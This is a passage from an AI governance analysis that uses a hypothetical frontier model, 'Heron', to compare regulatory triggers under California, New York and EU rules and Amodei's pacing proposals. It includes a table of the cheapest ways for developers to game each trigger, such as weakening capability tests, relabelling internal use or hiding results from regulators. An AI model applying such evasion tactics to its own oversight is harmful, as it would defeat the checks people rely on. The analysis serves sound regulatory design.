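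The hacking result of 1 May is the best evidence of danger in this story, yet it starts no new statutory duty in the United States. The company has to respond under its own policies, which California's law requires it to follow. Under the EU Code, the result can bring a full assessment forward. But unless the Commission asks, the company probably doesn't have to tell any government about the result until California's first summary is due, five months later.

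### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose better methods let the company build an equally capable Heron with half the compute, exactly 10²⁶ FLOP. California's and New York's laws apply only above that figure, so neither would cover the run. The company would no longer have to register, submit the summaries or publish the report, and it would have no legal duty to follow its own framework. Another round of fine-tuning would bring the duties back, because California counts later training. The EU duties would remain, although Heron would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on 13 March instead of 7 March if training still took four months. The company would have to cut the original compute to a twentieth to avoid the EU duties too, and even then the Commission could designate the model.

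If the company never releases Heron, it keeps all its Californian duties except the public report. New York's act no longer applies unless the company develops or operates the model partly in that state. The federal procedure has no release date to count back from. In the EU, the company could argue that it owes no notice for a model that will never reach the Union market, and that designing successors is a purely internal process. If it won that argument, California's Office of Emergency Services might be the only public body with a legal right to regular updates on Heron.

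Publishing the weights on 1 December changes few of the dates, because the preview has already triggered the state reports. But several duties lose their purpose, because anyone can download the weights without stealing them, and users can remove the safeguards. BIS could still restrict the company's own service, but it could not recall the downloaded copies. A limit on user numbers would be hard to apply, since no single company would know how many people use Heron.

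### Trigger events compared

| Trigger event | What it observes | Who can check it | When it fires for Heron | Cheapest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned compute | The size of the intended run | The company, and partly its cloud supplier | 10 months before general release | Budget just below the line and extend the run later |
| Compute used | Operations so far | The company and the data centre's operator | 7 to 9 months before | Move work into categories that don't count |
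| Test result | Performance under particular conditions | The company and testers with access | 7 months before | Give the model few attempts and poor tools |
| Forecast | What the company expects | Almost nobody outside | At any time, even before training | Postpone the determination |
| Announcement | What the company claims | Everyone can read it, but few can test it | When the company chooses | Say nothing |
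| Internal use | Staff relying on the model | Employees and embedded evaluators | 5 months before | Call the work an experiment |
| Release | Outsiders' access | Anyone | 1 month before, at the preview | Keep the model in-house |
| Transfer abroad | Chips, weights or access going to foreign users | Exporters, data centres and border officials | Before training for chips; at release for access | Work through a foreign start-up |
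| Wide use | Users or reliance | The host and its resellers | Months or years after | Split the service into several products |

A combination of triggers works best when avoiding one sets off another. A company that keeps Heron in-house to avoid a release rule will probably use it there, which sets off a rule about internal use. Compute and release triggers are a weaker pair, because a small, efficient model that stays in-house avoids both.

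### The Oxford survey

In autumn 2024, researchers from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed experts on how such thresholds should work (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers outside it. In all, 166 people took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any question. The researchers also ran an open consultation with 45 participants.

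| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| Compute alone should not decide whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be several types of threshold, with different roles and metrics | 1.13 |
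| Compute should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts agreed more about who should check a threshold than about what it should measure. They disagreed most over whether any thresholds should use training compute. Average support for using compute to choose systems for further scrutiny was −0.17 among people from the private sector and 0.79 among everyone else, though the private-sector group was probably about 25 people. Support was 1.46 for checking systems before deployment, 0.83 for checking them during training and 0.46 for checking them before training, when a rule based on planned compute would apply.

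Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive and warn that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The experts also answered just as OpenAI was introducing o1, a model that performed better when it reasoned for longer, so they might view training compute less favourably now.

### Compute as a filter, then tests

In the most common combined design, a compute threshold selects models for testing, and the test results determine whether heavier duties apply. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives one practical reason for starting with compute: training a frontier model costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so the threshold excludes smaller developers without a special exemption.

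Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous. A compute filter picks out 8 of the dangerous models and 36 of the 90 harmless ones. A test then detects 90% of the dangerous models it is given and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. If a duty applies only when a model meets both triggers, regulators need to test only the 44 models the filter picked out. They catch about seven dangerous models and burden about four harmless ones. If either trigger is enough, they have to test the other 56 models too. They then catch nearly all ten dangerous models but burden about 41 harmless ones. It therefore makes sense to accept either trigger for a light duty, such as a notice, and to require both for a heavy one, such as a delay to release.

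The objection is that even a good test cannot catch a dangerous model that the filter never selects. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that compute was useful while progress came from ever larger pre-training runs, whose size roughly predicted what a model could do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small version of o1 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's power to designate smaller models fills only part of this gap.

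### Duties that grow by stage

A rule can also add duties as a model develops. Heron's developer might have to give notice in February, maintain good security from March, test the model before staff start using it in July, publish a report before the preview, and undergo audits once millions of people use the model. This fits with Bommasani and colleagues' advice to choose each threshold for a particular policy goal. They also recommend that governments replace a measure that stops working, instead of only changing its threshold value.

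The weakness of this design is that a capability can arrive between stages, before the safeguards are ready. If the safeguards for a model like Heron take six months to build and the company starts on them after the May result, they will be ready on 1 November, four months after staff began using the model. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a similar objection to rules that halt a company only when it cannot convince auditors that its next model is safe. Westover compares such rules to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. The rules may also discourage companies from running hacking tests, since a bad result could stop their work. Requiring tests on fixed dates would make them harder to avoid, and a safety margin would give the company more time to build safeguards.

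### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company instead of the model. A developer would come under the rules if, for example, its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a certain amount. The rules would cover its activities as a whole, including how it protects research secrets and guards against sabotage by its own staff. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their products change quickly.

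Much of their argument is that training compute is hard to define. Runs often fail and restart from an earlier saved version, and it is unclear whether the repeated work should count. It is also unclear how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. A company might use a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then build a second model that needs too little compute to be covered. Lawmakers could settle each of these questions, but states might settle them differently, and companies would have reason to arrange their training around the answers.

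A spending threshold of $1 billion a year would probably cover Heron's developer before the company had planned the model. The rules would then still apply to the company, and the regulator could ask it about Heron, even if it halved its compute, kept the model in-house or published the weights.

However, the trigger would miss a company that spends $200 million a year and gets a dangerous model by training it on a larger rival's answers. A large developer might also divide its spending between affiliates, so the law would have to count their spending together. A regulator who knows that a company is large still does not know which of its models needs protection this month. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements should still depend on a model's properties. Their proposal works better as a way to decide who must answer questions than as a complete replacement for capability triggers.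 California's law already combines a test of the company with a test of the model, since its heavier duties apply only to developers with both large revenue and a large training run.

### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for legislation that combines several of these designs. It sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier.

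According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. For Heron, these duties would begin in March, and the government could stop training because of the May result.

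The speed limit is a new kind of trigger because it restricts one use of a model. A frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve future frontier models during a waiting period. Amodei would set this period at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. If the period started when training ended on 30 June, Heron could not work on its successors until the end of August or September. The company would then have about one or two months of such work before the preview, instead of four. Staff could still use Heron for other things during the waiting period.

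Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the difference between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation to competition and investor pressure. It also reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security.

Critics disagree about how much such delays achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. The six-week delay to pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from a very uncertain model, but they suggest that restricting how a company uses its best model can slow progress more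 than delaying a training run while the rest of its research continues. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14-day waits across six generations of models would delay progress by at most 84 days, and argues that Anthropic should stop altogether.

The trigger for the wait is also easy to avoid as it stands. Amodei's passage gives no measure of "significantly greater", so a company could avoid the wait by making a series of small updates, as it could with California's rule on modified models. Lifland generously assumes in his estimate that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. Anthropic's own 14-day wait starts after training, which does not clearly stop a company from using an unfinished model, such as Heron in May, for research. It would be safer to compare each version with the last one that had completed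 a wait, and to apply the trigger to unfinished models too.

Amodei's fifth principle would let an agency block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, says that Amodei now prefers this to a cap on research computing because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Parekh also points out that this principle, combined with the power to block training, comes close to a licence to train.

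Westover's main objection here is that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements while companies pressed them to approve. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead have companies disclose how they divide their computing, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and limit the share used to improve capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in AI progress, by a year. An auditor can check a share of computing more easily than an argument about safety, but the cap would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research.

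The proposals also face political obstacles. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Twelve days before Amodei's essay, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing AI would mean in practice. Amodei has since specified the length of the waiting period, but an agency would still have to set the capability thresholds.

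### Who could verify a determination

If a training run can depend on a finding about a model's capability, someone other than the developer needs to be able to check that finding. Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in either California's or New York's law. Most checking that outsiders do inside companies therefore rests on voluntary agreements.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

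Evaluators with this access might learn of Heron's hacking result within days and see whether staff really treat the model as an experiment. But the number of attempts, the tools and the amount of computing behind the result could be confidential. METR's work on Anthropic's research pace showed that evaluators may be free to publish a conclusion even when the company has redacted most of the evidence for it. A better agreement would protect technical methods but always allow evaluators to publish which threshold they considered, whether they think the model has reached it and when the first strong evidence appeared. A regulator could receive the full report.

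Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to give such access. Parekh compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where examiners work on site. But bank examiners have legal powers and work for the supervisor, whereas METR depends on voluntary agreements with companies.

Government testers can have powers that private evaluators lack. The European Commission has been able to demand access to models since August 2026. In the United States, the National Security Agency can use classified knowledge of real attacks, but outsiders then cannot check its tests. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a paper from the advocacy group ARI, claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases based on unspecified criteria. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process in response. That process should at least require the agency to give the developer written reasons and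 to apply the same test to competitors' models.

Whistleblowers can reveal what happened before the evaluators arrived. If Heron's testers saw the result on 1 May and management dated its determination 1 September, an employee could report the gap. Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear whistleblower protections and safe harbours, which shield outside researchers from legal action when they test models. Whistleblower protections are more useful if the law also requires companies to keep dated records of tests, because an employee can then point to specific records.

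Penalties must also make lying to a regulator unprofitable. Suppose that reporting the May result honestly would delay Heron's preview by two months, and the company expects to earn $30 million a month from the model. Hiding the result is then worth $60 million. If the chance of being caught is 20%, the penalty must exceed $300 million to outweigh that gain on average. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, and the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $60 million for this company, so both are far too low. If embedded evaluators raised the chance of detection to 90%, a penalty of about $67 million would be enough.

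Lawsuits could add to that cost if the hidden capability later caused harm. Amodei argues that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and strongly supports this position in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But damages come only after the harm, and a company that expects to avoid an accident may give them little weight when deciding what to report.
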